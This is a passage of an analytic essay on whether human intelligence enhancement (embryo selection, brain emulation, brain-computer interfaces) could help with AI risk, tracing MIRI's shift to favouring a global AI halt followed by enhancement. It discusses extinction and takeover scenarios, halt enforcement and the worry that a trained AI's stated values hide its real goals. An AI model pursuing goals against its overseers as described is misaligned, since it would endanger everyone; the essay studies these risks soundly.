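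The recent results make Benson-Tilsen's 2023 estimate of 3% to 10% hard to defend. They weaken his first premise much less, since someone could think AGI has a 60% or 70% chance of arriving within 15 years and still accept that premise.

### The time children need

Benson-Tilsen also put his case to effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. In the discussion under *New cause area*, a commenter called time the biggest obstacle. A child enhanced today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, which would be too late if AGI arrived within 15. The commenter thought working directly on alignment was more tractable.

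Benson-Tilsen replied that 15 to 20 years might be enough, since he believed John von Neumann had begun making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. But he accepts that germline methods are almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years.

His main answer is that the critic confused two meanings of "short timelines". The objection is correct if the phrase means that AGI will in fact arrive soon, but someone who only expects AGI soon should still allow for being wrong. He argues that even a person whose median estimate for AGI is under 15 years should value having enhanced people make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, which he estimates would cut existential risk by about a percentage point. Given his figures for how long the enhanced people would take to grow up, 20 to 25 of those 40 years would remain for finishing the technology and for the work those people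 would then have to do.

The commenter found this partly convincing. Its weakest part is Benson-Tilsen's assumption that ten years would be saved, since the actual saving would depend on how far money can speed up the biology. He also describes some of the assumptions behind his calculation as "rather questionable". The estimate has to be reduced further if enhanced people might fail to make the world safe. If they had only an even chance of success, the benefit would be half as large.

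### The portfolio argument

Benson-Tilsen's fourth premise would matter even if everyone agreed about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a field correctly believes that AGI will probably come within ten years. Each funder ranks the available projects and funds only the few at the top, all of which would help within ten years. A project that would help only in thirty years gets no funding, although nobody decided that it deserved none. The funders' mistake is that they don't check what everyone else is already funding.

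The size of the mistake depends on how quickly extra money loses its effect. Let $p$ be the probability that AGI comes early, $B$ the field's budget and $x$ the amount it spends on slow projects. If the good done in each case grows with the square root of spending, the field should choose $x$ to maximise

$$p\sqrt{B-x} + (1-p)\sqrt{x}$$

The best share for slow projects is then

$$\frac{x}{B} = \frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

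With $p$ at 80%, slow projects should get about 6% of the budget. If a hundred funders with a million dollars each all back fast projects, the last of them could do about five times as much good by switching. With $p$ at 95%, the right share for slow projects falls to about 0.3%. The square root is only an illustration, and the formula also assumes that a dollar is equally useful in both kinds of project. But the example shows that the portfolio argument supports modest spending on slow projects, and that the amount still depends heavily on the AGI date.

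Neglect of slow projects can also perpetuate itself. People don't propose them because they expect no funding, and funders see few good proposals, so they have little reason to reconsider. Benson-Tilsen adds that many people in the field take their AGI timelines from one another, so the consensus is less reliable than the number of people who hold it suggests.

Someone with short timelines can answer that work aimed at an early AGI often remains useful if AGI is late, while work aimed at a late AGI is less often useful if it arrives early. Work aimed at an early AGI may also do more good per dollar, because the danger is greater in that case and there are fewer people to deal with it. Both points justify favoring fast projects, but they don't justify spending nothing on slow ones unless the advantage is very large.

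Another critic doubted that AGI timelines contributed much to the shortage of funding, and blamed the law and social stigma. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had spoken to tens of people who gave short timelines as a main reason for thinking germline methods would not help. That is reasonable evidence about the people he talks to, many of whom presumably worry about AGI, but weak evidence of why governments and ordinary medical funders don't fund the work.

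The sums are small. Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes germline methods, received about $106,500 on Manifund over roughly ten months from early 2025, including one donation of $75,000. The project may have had other income. By comparison, MIRI expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018.

### Some resources, or a plan to rely on

A project can deserve money even if it will probably fail. Relying on it is different, because anyone who does so needs it to succeed and may give up other things for it. The commenter who raised the problem of time was willing to treat enhancement as a hedge, a "secondary strategy" that might receive some of the funds. Benson-Tilsen conceded in reply that it should not immediately become a top priority for effective altruists, but asked that some of them investigate whether it deserved much more investment. The four premises support this limited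 request.

In 2026 he went further and wrote that enhancement should be among the top priorities for reducing the risk from AGI, even for people who are confident that AGI will come soon. This claim depends on a further premise, that today's researchers have almost no chance of solving alignment. If that is true, a world with AGI in five years is probably lost whatever anyone funds, so effort does more good in the worlds where there is time for something else to work. He thinks the next dollar would do much more good if it went towards enhancement or a global ban on AGI research than towards alignment research. He suspects Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, though he does not claim to speak for them.

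MIRI's 2017 position was compatible with pursuing enhancement, though not with relying on it. MIRI expected AGI to come before the alternatives and planned accordingly, but it also thought less likely paths deserved some of the world's resources. It satisfied Benson-Tilsen's first premise, because a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035 rules out being 80% sure of AGI within 15 years. He and MIRI could still have disagreed about how much money enhancement should get and whether it was better to rely on aligned AGI. MIRI then had more hope for alignment than he has now.

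## Pause AI, then enhance humans: MIRI's position since 2023

Since 2023 MIRI has asked governments to pause AI development, which it usually calls a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to use that time to produce smarter people, who would then work on alignment. MIRI's 2017 plan relied on a limited AGI instead of a pause.

### Early doubts about delay

In 2016, Scientific American asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world. After a long list of economic reforms, he proposed a research project on an island, with pay to match the top hedge funds, where people could work on parts of AGI without publishing results that brought the danger closer. He did not propose stopping anyone else from working on AI. He thought no law could delay AI for very long, because computers were already everywhere, unless the ruler had magical powers or an unshakeable regime.

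Delay came up again in September 2021, in the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. A participant asked whether it was hopeless to try to make the public so afraid of AGI research that every project became harder. Yudkowsky wondered whether this would delay AGI by three months or two years, and asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He also feared that a frightened public might block the one project able to use a breakthrough in alignment, or that officials might decide their own country had to build AGI first.

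He saw some value in delay. In his preface to the transcript, he wrote that it is better for the world to end in a year than immediately, in case something turns up. But he complained that nobody had described how public fear would lead to survival. He said he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, but that Earth was never going to do that.

Enhancement could have given the delay a purpose, but only if the delay lasted much longer than two years. Yudkowsky did not raise the possibility in that exchange.

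### Spring 2023

In a March 2023 TIME magazine article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, the computations that produce AI models. An international agreement would enforce the moratorium. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him the day after the article came out and released the interview in April.

Yudkowsky told Patel that he had thought governments were very unlikely to adopt such a measure and had assumed it had no popular support. Friends then told him that people outside the technology industry were more open to it. He decided it would be foolish not to even try to say what should happen, though he still expected everyone to die.

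Patel asked what the plan was if the world stopped for a few years. Yudkowsky answered that "alignment will not be solved in a few years" and that he hoped human intelligence enhancement would work. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people, but did not quite rule them out. He said this was why the TIME article had exempted AI that worked only on biology and had not learned from internet text. He said people on a sane planet would shut AI down and work on enhancement.

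At that point enhancement was only one of several long shots, which Yudkowsky called "Hail Mary passes". Another was to use brain scanners to train people to notice when they were rationalising. He also suggested releasing a billion well-behaved chatbots on Twitter to spread sanity, and scanning a brain to make an upload that engineers could upgrade or speed up. He considered uploads quite dangerous, though less lethal than AI. When Patel asked how many of the futures where humanity survives include enhancement, Yudkowsky gave no figure.

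He was more definite by mid-2023, when he named augmentation as the best agenda for a new organisation. In another reply he summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", as opposed to backing off to solve alignment with a clever theory.

### The 2024 strategy update

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He wrote that MIRI had until recently put much more hope in a solution that relied on aligned AI. It changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction. MIRI still thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

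Timelines had shortened too. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. In autumn 2023, a poll asked most of MIRI's researchers how many years away AGI was. The median answer was 9 and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. If the median was right, a child conceived that autumn would be about eight when AGI arrived.

A footnote presented Soares's idea that researchers should stop trying to build AGI from scratch and pursue brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead. In support of this, Bourgon argued that regulators could end a halt only after deciding that AI research had become safe, which they might find very hard to judge. Enhancement, he argued, has far lower risks and much clearer criteria for success. Enhanced people could also provide many of the near-term benefits that others hope to get from aligned AGI.

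According to the footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability", and that smarter people should do it, perhaps after uploading. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope about this, so in early 2024 it was more the view of the institute's two best-known thinkers than an official programme.

Yudkowsky went further in a social media post that a commenter quoted under the update. He wrote that he no longer believed this civilisation would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions could not tell real alignment research from bogus research. He thought it would need intelligence augmentation first. If he is right, even a 50-year pause would achieve little unless someone used it to make people smarter.

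A worldwide stop followed by enhancement also featured in a prediction market that Yudkowsky ran on Manifold, a site where users bet on questions. He asked what the reason would be if AGI turned out all right. In early 2024 the leading answer was that humanity had coordinated to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop augmentation, uploading or some other way past humanity's present fragility. This ranking came from bettors and is not a MIRI forecast. Around the same time, forecasters on another site, Metaculus, gave uploading a 1% chance of arriving before AGI. The two results are compatible because the Manifold market only compared explanations for a good outcome, and even the leading one could be very unlikely to happen.

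### Would MIRI do the work itself?

Readers of the update asked whether MIRI would put its own resources into enhancement. One asked whether it would help to explore methods that might be quick and cheap to test. Someone who was apparently on MIRI's staff replied that they were interested in hearing about such methods but thought it pretty unlikely that MIRI should work on them directly. To them, encouraging others seemed better, to the extent that people at MIRI agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky.

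The reply contained no further reason, but lack of expertise is a plausible one. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares later invited funders, scientists and policymakers to contact them about enhancement, saying they were not experts in the biotechnology but could make introductions.

Another commenter argued that even if a halt is the more urgent cause, someone should start building a field of uploading research now, because a pause might be short or fragile and trained researchers could use it from the first day. This is a good argument for doing some of the work in advance, since a shorter halt might then be enough. A year later, a person working on gene editing made the similar point that it would be unfortunate to get a pause and have no plan for it.

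### The book and later interviews

In January 2025 Daniel Faggella, who hosts a series on AI governance, interviewed Yudkowsky for a conversation titled *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. Yudkowsky spoke at length about the limits of human thinking and how rarely people get a new kind of project right the first time. A listener who largely agreed with him about these limits wondered whether changing organisations and personal habits might correct overconfidence without changing the brain. Yudkowsky's remark about institutions that cannot recognise real alignment work suggests he would doubt this, since those institutions would have to reform themselves.

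Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In the book's online supplement, they write that making humans smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. They also say it cannot run alongside AI development, because even if existing AI helped someone enhance people well past Einstein's level, the enhanced people probably could not design a safe superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want AI companies to shut down first.

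In their view, someone who dislikes enhancement can still join them in stopping AI, and people can argue later about whether to ban enhancement or subsidise it. They also want humanity to invest in several paths that avoid AI. Enhancement currently looks the most promising to them, though they remain very uncertain that it would work.

Their supplement also says that a long halt may lead to human enhancement whether or not anyone plans it. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also on the book's website, argues that biotechnology is maturing as well, and that if humanity prevents superintelligence for several decades, it will have to deal with the arrival of significantly smarter, genetically engineered people.

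In January 2026 Yudkowsky discussed uploads in an online debate with three other veterans of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to improve people. They were the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the philosopher Max More and the futurist Natasha Vita-More. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary with quotations, Sandberg has long advocated brain emulation and considers it slow and messy but viable. He expects it to become more feasible as AI makes data centres cheaper.

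Yudkowsky was fairly receptive. He imagined a hundred human uploads who were "extremely paranoid". They would modify one upload, compare it with the others to see what changed, and proceed carefully until they reached superintelligence or could at least solve alignment. Yudkowsky had "some hope" for augmentation in general, because many humans start out friendly and one can tell whether an attempt to make them smarter has worked. He thinks training a young AI to say the right things gives no such assurance about its goals once it is far smarter than its makers.

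Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who supports building AGI, describes Yudkowsky as sceptical when the discussion turned to merging with AI or using it to improve human thinking. That need not conflict with the other account, since cautious colleagues could modify an upload without merging it with an AI.

### How long a pause?

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team proposes a halt that would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades.

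They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. But alignment is probably difficult, experts disagree about how difficult, and confidence in a solution is hard to justify. They therefore want the world to prepare for a long halt, which governments could shorten if they later decided less time was enough. They also expect governments to want at least several years to deal with other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, even if someone solved alignment quickly.

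In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A child born at the start of that delay would be about ten at the end of it, so a plan that relied on germline methods would need the longer halt that MIRI wants.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions but do not mention enhanced humans among them. The conditions include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A globally monitored project would then develop AI cautiously.

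This is in tension with Yudkowsky's view that present institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he is right, a consensus among them might be wrong, and the halt would end too early. Enhanced researchers could make such a consensus more trustworthy, but this is an inference about how the two proposals might fit together. Governments that object to enhancement would also be harder to persuade to join a treaty that relied on it.

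Some commenters on the 2024 update thought that ordinary researchers might need much less time. One thought they might solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The commenter argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and that many of them had similar intellectual backgrounds. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong assumption, and then Einstein's new idea changed the field quickly. If alignment is like that, a pause could succeed without enhancing anyone. MIRI's failure to solve the problem is weak evidence against this view, because so few people have worked on it.

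### Objections to a long halt

A halt that lasts for decades needs almost every country to obey it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Scher and colleagues want those two countries to lead a coalition that finds the world's AI chips and monitors how people use them. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

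The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further if those failed. In the debate, Yudkowsky gave the example of North Korea building AI in defiance of an agreement, and the United States and China bombing its data centres with conventional weapons. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, he and Soares say that nations would not reject a ban if they understood the threat. That is optimistic, since a government could understand the threat and still gamble on its own project. Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict whether their measures would work, and that leaving AI chips in existence might allow a country to build superintelligence before others could intervene. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they judged the political drawbacks too great.

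Better algorithms create a separate difficulty, because they let developers do more with the same chips. The draft treaty bans training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and requires approval for those above $10^{22}$. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the computation needed after $n$ years for what now takes $10^{24}$ operations would be

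$$C(n) = \frac{10^{24}}{3^{n}}$$

This would drop below $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, so anyone could then train such a system without asking for approval. After ten years it would be about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$, which a single chip performing $10^{14}$ operations a second could complete in two days. A halt that restricted only chips would therefore fail long before a genetically enhanced child grew up.

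MIRI's answer is to ban the research as well. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because progress can also come in sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could detect most forbidden work. That may be true at first, but over several decades many more people could learn the published methods. Sandberg argued in the debate that AI is also becoming smaller and more efficient, whereas nuclear weapons still require enormous enrichment plants that are hard to hide.

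The research ban could also affect brain emulation. Scher and colleagues would allow the restrictions to expand to other ways of building AI if those seemed likely to produce superintelligence. The expanded restrictions might cover some brain research, and inspectors would have to distinguish it from the work that uploading needs.

Max More's objection is that delay itself kills people. Everyone is dying of ageing, AGI might cure it, and whoever blocks AGI bears some responsibility for the deaths in the meantime. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If $d$ people die each year, $N$ people are alive, and a halt of $T$ years lowers the probability of extinction by $\Delta$, the halt saves more lives than it costs when

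$$\Delta > \frac{dT}{N}$$

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. On the generous assumption that a well-behaved AGI would end all deaths at once, a 30-year halt must lower the probability of extinction by about 23 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, but by this count, eliminating that risk would justify a halt of only about 13 years. MIRI's leadership puts the probability above 90%, which would justify a much longer halt if it removed most of the risk. The count also excludes people not yet born, and including them makes the case for waiting far stronger.

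Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI, though it would still allow the use of existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Yudkowsky and Soares add that smarter people could speed up medicine themselves, but this would not help those who died before the enhanced researchers were ready.

More also fears that stopping AI everywhere would require a global authoritarian regime. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply is strong on superintelligence but weaker against the possibility, raised by a commenter after Yudkowsky's 2025 interview, that oppressive governments would slowly spread during a pause of several generations.

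### Was this a reversal?

MIRI's recommendation changed. In 2021 Yudkowsky saw no purpose in a delay, but two years later he was calling for an indefinite worldwide one. He and Soares still expect AGI to arrive before human enhancement unless someone stops AGI development, which is why they say the two cannot proceed side by side.

MIRI's estimates of what a partial pause would achieve have hardly changed either. The 2025 treaty paper's figures of six months and a couple of years are close to the three months and two years that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2021. MIRI now thinks a halt covering every country is possible, though unlikely. If it spared brain research, such a halt would greatly weaken Yudkowsky's 2006 argument that AI would come before upgraded uploads. tsvibt therefore seems right to read Yudkowsky's support for augmentation as conditional on a delay.

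The changed assumption about delay only partly explains MIRI's new position. If MIRI had still had its 2017 hopes for alignment, it could have spent the extra decades on alignment research by unenhanced people, or it might not have wanted a halt at all. In the discussion of the 2024 update, someone who appears to speak for MIRI wrote that if AI were easy to use safely for concrete tasks, the priority would be to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world, which is essentially the 2017 plan. MIRI chose a halt because it lost faith in that plan, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose enhancement as the main use of the halt because they had also lost faith in unenhanced researchers.

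One commenter on the update had urged MIRI as early as 2011 to consider enhancement. The commenter thought MIRI was then too confident that it could itself quickly solve both AGI and alignment, and suspected that it had since become too confident that alignment was beyond present-day humans. If so, a long pause would still be valuable, but enhancing humans would be only one of several good ways to use it.

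## The case that human-first routes fail or backfire at any date

A pause of several decades would give slow routes time to finish, but it would not fix a route that can't do the job or that makes the danger worse. Carl Shulman (2023) raised objections about both speed and danger in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, his reply to a LessWrong post that called for people to augment their minds before AI slipped out of human control. He wrote that genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect, so it matters only to someone betting on long timelines. That objection no longer applies if AGI is late. He also objected that research on whole brain emulation could let someone build AGI first, which remains a concern even on long timelines.

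### Neuromorphic spillover

To build an emulation, researchers need a map of which neurons connect to which, a model of how each kind of neuron responds to signals, and a model of how neurons and their connections change over minutes, hours and days. Without those slower changes, the emulated person could not form new memories or ideas. A working model of them would partly describe how the brain learns. If the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses much the same learning method throughout, a good model of one small patch might explain much of how the rest learns. An AI developer could build a much larger network from that model, train it on ordinary data, and use engineered parts to fill gaps in the biological model. This would be easier than emulating a person because the developer would not have to copy anyone's memories or character.

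The AI would not inherit human motives either. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, summarizing Bostrom's book, says that a machine that copies only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this argument at length. Its author uses "partial brain emulation" for anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. Some parts of the job are much harder than others, because some brain regions are easier to reach, some processes take milliseconds while others take days, and scanners that show fine detail cover little tissue. A project that falls short will therefore probably leave some parts working. The author thinks that solving nearly everything would be great, because an emulated person could become more intelligent and then stop AGI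 from killing everyone, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad. Flourish, a company the author says has $500 million in funding, is already looking for the brain's "core algorithm" and would presumably welcome the partial results.

A simple calculation shows how likely success must be to justify the risk. Let $s$ be the chance that a project reaches a full emulation, $b$ the amount by which success lowers the probability of extinction, and $h$ the amount by which partial success raises it. If every failed project leaves partial results behind, the project reduces the overall risk when

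$$s > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of extinction is 50%, that a full emulation would lower it to 20%, and that partial results would raise it to 60%. The project needs a better than 25% chance of success to reduce the overall risk. For someone who starts at 95%, partial results can add at most 5 points, so if a full emulation would lower the probability to 50%, a 10% chance of success is enough to break even. People as pessimistic as MIRI's leaders therefore have less reason than others to reject the project because of spillover, though the calculation ignores any years of life lost if AGI comes sooner. The essay also acknowledges that a crash project could make sense in some circumstances.

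Emulation researchers might try to avoid producing anything an AI developer could use. They could keep the whole project secret, but the author doubts that a project large enough to succeed could avoid leaks. They could model only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slow changes, but the emulation would then be unable to learn, and the author expects it to be about as useful as a language model. Or they could copy a brain in complete detail without trying to understand it. The author replies that practical proposals for emulation save effort by moving away from pure copying, and that a tool able to copy a whole brain could copy a patch of cortex first.

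The plan to copy the brain without understanding it also conflicts with a claim by Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and leading advocate of emulation who founded the science foundation Carboncopies. Some time after MIRI interviewed him for *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), Koene said that researchers would understand the brain's algorithms before they could emulate a whole brain. One counterargument is that engineers might be able to run a brain the way anyone can run a program that factorises large numbers, without knowing how it works. But that is possible with the program because engineers know exactly how a processor carries out instructions. They don't know this about neurons, and to find out which details of a cell matter, they need some idea of what the cell is doing.

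Simulating every detail instead would take enormous computing power. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a critic who is apparently the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes gave the example of Pong, a 1972 video game that even the fastest modern computer could not run in real time by simulating the individual transistors.

The evidence from history is thin. The essay's author has the impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. That may be right, but the argument then rests on reasoning about future research, not on a record of past leaks. In a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, none of the respondents from among the 100 most cited AI authors chose emulation as an approach that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, while 46% of participants at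 AGI conferences did. The question was about emulation itself, so the answers are weak evidence about how useful partial results would be.

#### Why a map of the brain might help

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) agrees that someone would probably build brain-like AGI before an emulation was ready, but he still supports connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. In his theory, the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives such as hunger and the social instincts. AI developers want to know how the cortex learns, whereas alignment researchers would like to know how a brain comes to feel compassion, so that they could give a machine something similar.

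Byrnes thinks a map would be much more useful to the alignment researchers. Connections in the cortex mostly record what a brain has already learned, much like the trained parameters of an AI model, and reveal the learning method only indirectly. The wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem is more informative because it forms hundreds of separate circuits, each with a particular job. IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* similarly argues that these deep structures could help AI developers design better reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour during training.

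The critic in the comments estimated that the relevant part of the brain contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that laboratories carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Maps could show researchers which groups to study first, but they would not replace these studies.

Byrnes thinks that if researchers already had a complete map of a human brain when they learned how brains work, emulation and brain-like AGI might arrive at almost the same time. With very good secrecy and luck, emulation might even come a few years earlier. He lists several things that could prevent this, such as memories that don't transfer well to computer hardware. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he again doubted that researchers could turn a scan into a working mind without understanding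 the brain.

The essay's author remains suspicious because AI safety researchers have often justified speeding up AI a little for the sake of alignment, with bad results. The author compares a funder to a buyer at a used-car lot that probably has a good deal somewhere, but who can't tell which car it is. The critic thinks this is an overreaction and wants people to judge each project on its merits. Byrnes has the better argument on brain maps, if his theory of the brain is correct. The essay's author and the critic agree that an organisation trying to build a true human emulation would probably do more harm than good.

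### Too little gain

Someone with an IQ of 200 might be no better than an ordinary person at controlling a machine far above that level. Shulman argued that the available enhancements could not keep people competitive with AGI for more than a few weeks or months, because AI research would keep improving the machines while brains stayed much the same. A person joined to an AI would soon be, in effect, an AI system. This is a serious problem for the plan in *We have to Upgrade*, and a later AGI date would not solve it, because the same gap would open whenever AGI arrived.

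Under MIRI's plan, the enhanced researchers would solve alignment before anyone built a superintelligence, so they would not have to keep up with one. Nobody would need to outwit a machine that shared its designers' goals. Shulman also thought enhancement could help mainly through better early decisions, such as aligning the first AGI. Brain-computer interfaces might help without making anyone smarter, for example by letting American and Chinese leaders verify that the other side was telling the truth about an AGI treaty.

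This reply works only if people that intelligent can solve alignment, and nobody knows whether they can. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen stops at seven standard deviations because going further would add unnecessary risk, but he has no proof that seven is enough. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argued that a much smaller average increase of 20 or 30 IQ points might make a significant difference, because humans are a young species barely past the minimum intelligence needed for technology. This is a good reason to think that people could be much better at hard problems, but it does not show that they could solve alignment.

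How much intelligence researchers need also depends on what counts as a solution. The critic of the emulation essay thinks it would be enough to give a superintelligence a good disposition, much as each generation hands the world to the next without controlling what it will do. The essay's author thinks researchers must also solve reflective stability, the problem of keeping a mind's goals intact while it changes itself. Modest gains in intelligence, or none, might meet the critic's standard, but the author's could be too high even for people far smarter than Einstein.

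The researchers would also have to succeed without practising on a real superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, argues that extra brainpower is especially valuable for problems that allow only one attempt, because theory has to replace trial and error. The critic answers that enhanced people would still need time for work that must be done in sequence, and might still need experimental data. Enhanced researchers therefore can't shorten the working years, $w$, without limit.

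Finally, the reply requires that nobody else build an unaligned superintelligence while the enhanced researchers work. If someone does, the researchers face the same contest that Shulman expects them to lose. MIRI's reply therefore answers the objection only if the original condition, $A > L + w$, holds, whether on its own or because a halt keeps it true.

Emulations are a partial exception. Shulman pointed out that their operators could copy them, speed them up and gradually enhance them into superintelligences descended from human minds. But each enhancement might change what the emulation values.

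### Changed values

Germline methods start with a normal human brain, use genetic variants that people already carry, and give the child an ordinary human childhood. A small genetic shift would therefore produce someone much like the bright people who already exist. This reasoning doesn't extend to seven standard deviations, because a person at that level would combine more of these variants than anyone now alive. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that nobody understands the extremes of cognitive ability well.

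Upbringing might affect these children's values more than the genes do. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that parents willing to use a controversial technology could be unusually reckless, or could push their children into their own causes. People persecuted for being enhanced might turn against society. Selecting for IQ might also produce people who are more capable but not wiser, which he compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. He lists these as possible objections and says he does not believe many of them as stated.

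People building an emulation, by contrast, might fill gaps in their model with whatever performs well. The emulation essay describes a hypothetical copy that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as its artificial learning rules change it. Short tests would not detect the problem.

An emulation could also damage its values by accident while editing itself to improve, or great power could corrupt it. The *Overview* rates the danger of altered values as "much higher" for emulation than for the other approaches. Even so, the essay's author thinks the danger from AGI is great enough to make a true emulation worth the risk. The author's main objection is that researchers would probably never produce one.

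*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful, because people can observe their own thinking and so may be able to steer their values better than a laboratory can steer an AI's. They should also get better at this as they become more intelligent. But someone whose values had already shifted would use the new values to judge the shift. Yudkowsky's imagined group of a hundred paranoid uploads avoids this problem, because unmodified copies would examine the modified one. So although emulation carries the greatest risk to values, it also allows the best check, since nobody can keep an unedited copy of a child or a living adult for comparison.

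Shulman saw no sense in using brain-computer interfaces to give an advanced AI the power to read and write human brains unless its makers already trusted it. An interface between two people's brains would avoid that problem.

### Faster AI research

Enhanced people would choose their own careers, and some would work on AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that augmentation would be open to everyone, because limiting it to people with good intentions seems impractical and unfair. Benson-Tilsen suggests that theoretical research on AGI might gain a great deal, because it depends on difficult ideas. It is also hard to regulate, since people can do it with ordinary computers. Companies that train large models would benefit less directly, but they have the money to recruit enhanced people.

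Human enhancement might speed up regulation much less than it speeds up AI development. Regulation depends on explaining the danger and negotiating rules, and most of the people who must do this are already alive and would not be enhanced. Alignment research could also lag, because researchers can run fewer informative experiments and new ideas often rule out approaches instead of suggesting more. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment would benefit mainly from extremely intelligent people, whereas AI development could also use many who were only somewhat smarter.

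Suppose that at today's speed alignment would take $T_a$ years and AGI $T_c$ years, and that enhancement multiplies the two speeds by $k_a$ and $k_c$. Alignment comes first only if

$$\frac{k_a}{k_c} > \frac{T_a}{T_c}$$

If alignment needs 60 years and AGI needs 20, alignment research must speed up more than three times as much as AI research to finish first. Doubling both speeds would bring AGI in 10 years and alignment in 30, so the catastrophe would still happen, only sooner. A later AGI date lowers the required ratio. But if AGI is late because nobody has the right ideas, enhanced theorists are the people most likely to find them.

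Benson-Tilsen's shortest reply is a reversal test, which is different from the reversal check for timelines. He asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AGI. If it would not, he argues, the present level is unlikely to be the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. In part 2 he gives a counterargument, that institutions have adapted to people's present abilities, so a rapid change could weaken whatever control institutions have over dangerous technology.

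Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones do. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon must know where to cut and what to do next. Aligned AGI does need more ideas than unaligned AGI, but that doesn't settle the matter, because he believes unaligned AGI still requires several unknown ideas, and enhanced people might find those first.

His last reply is that smarter AI researchers would see the danger more easily. If many obviously more capable people warned against AGI, the remaining researchers would also find it harder to dismiss the warnings. The evidence so far is discouraging because, as he notes, people keep joining AI companies despite prominent warnings. A commenter on part 2 added that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risk from AI. But 145 is only three standard deviations above the mean, so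 this is weak evidence about people seven standard deviations above it.

### Which routes the objections affect, and what MIRI people have endorsed

Spillover mainly affects emulation. A polygenic score links genetic variants to ability without explaining how a brain produces it, so it gives an AI developer little to copy. Brain-computer interfaces fall between these two because they may require better access to the brain.

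| Route | Spillover | Too little gain | Changed values | Faster AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Serious | Weak objection if copies can run fast | Serious | Possible, since copies could work on AI |
| Germline methods | Slight | Uncertain even at seven standard deviations | Slight for small shifts, unknown at the extremes | Serious |
| Gene editing in adults | Slight | Serious for most people | Uncertain | Possible |
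| Brain-computer interfaces | Some | Serious | Serious if linked to an untrusted AI | Possible |

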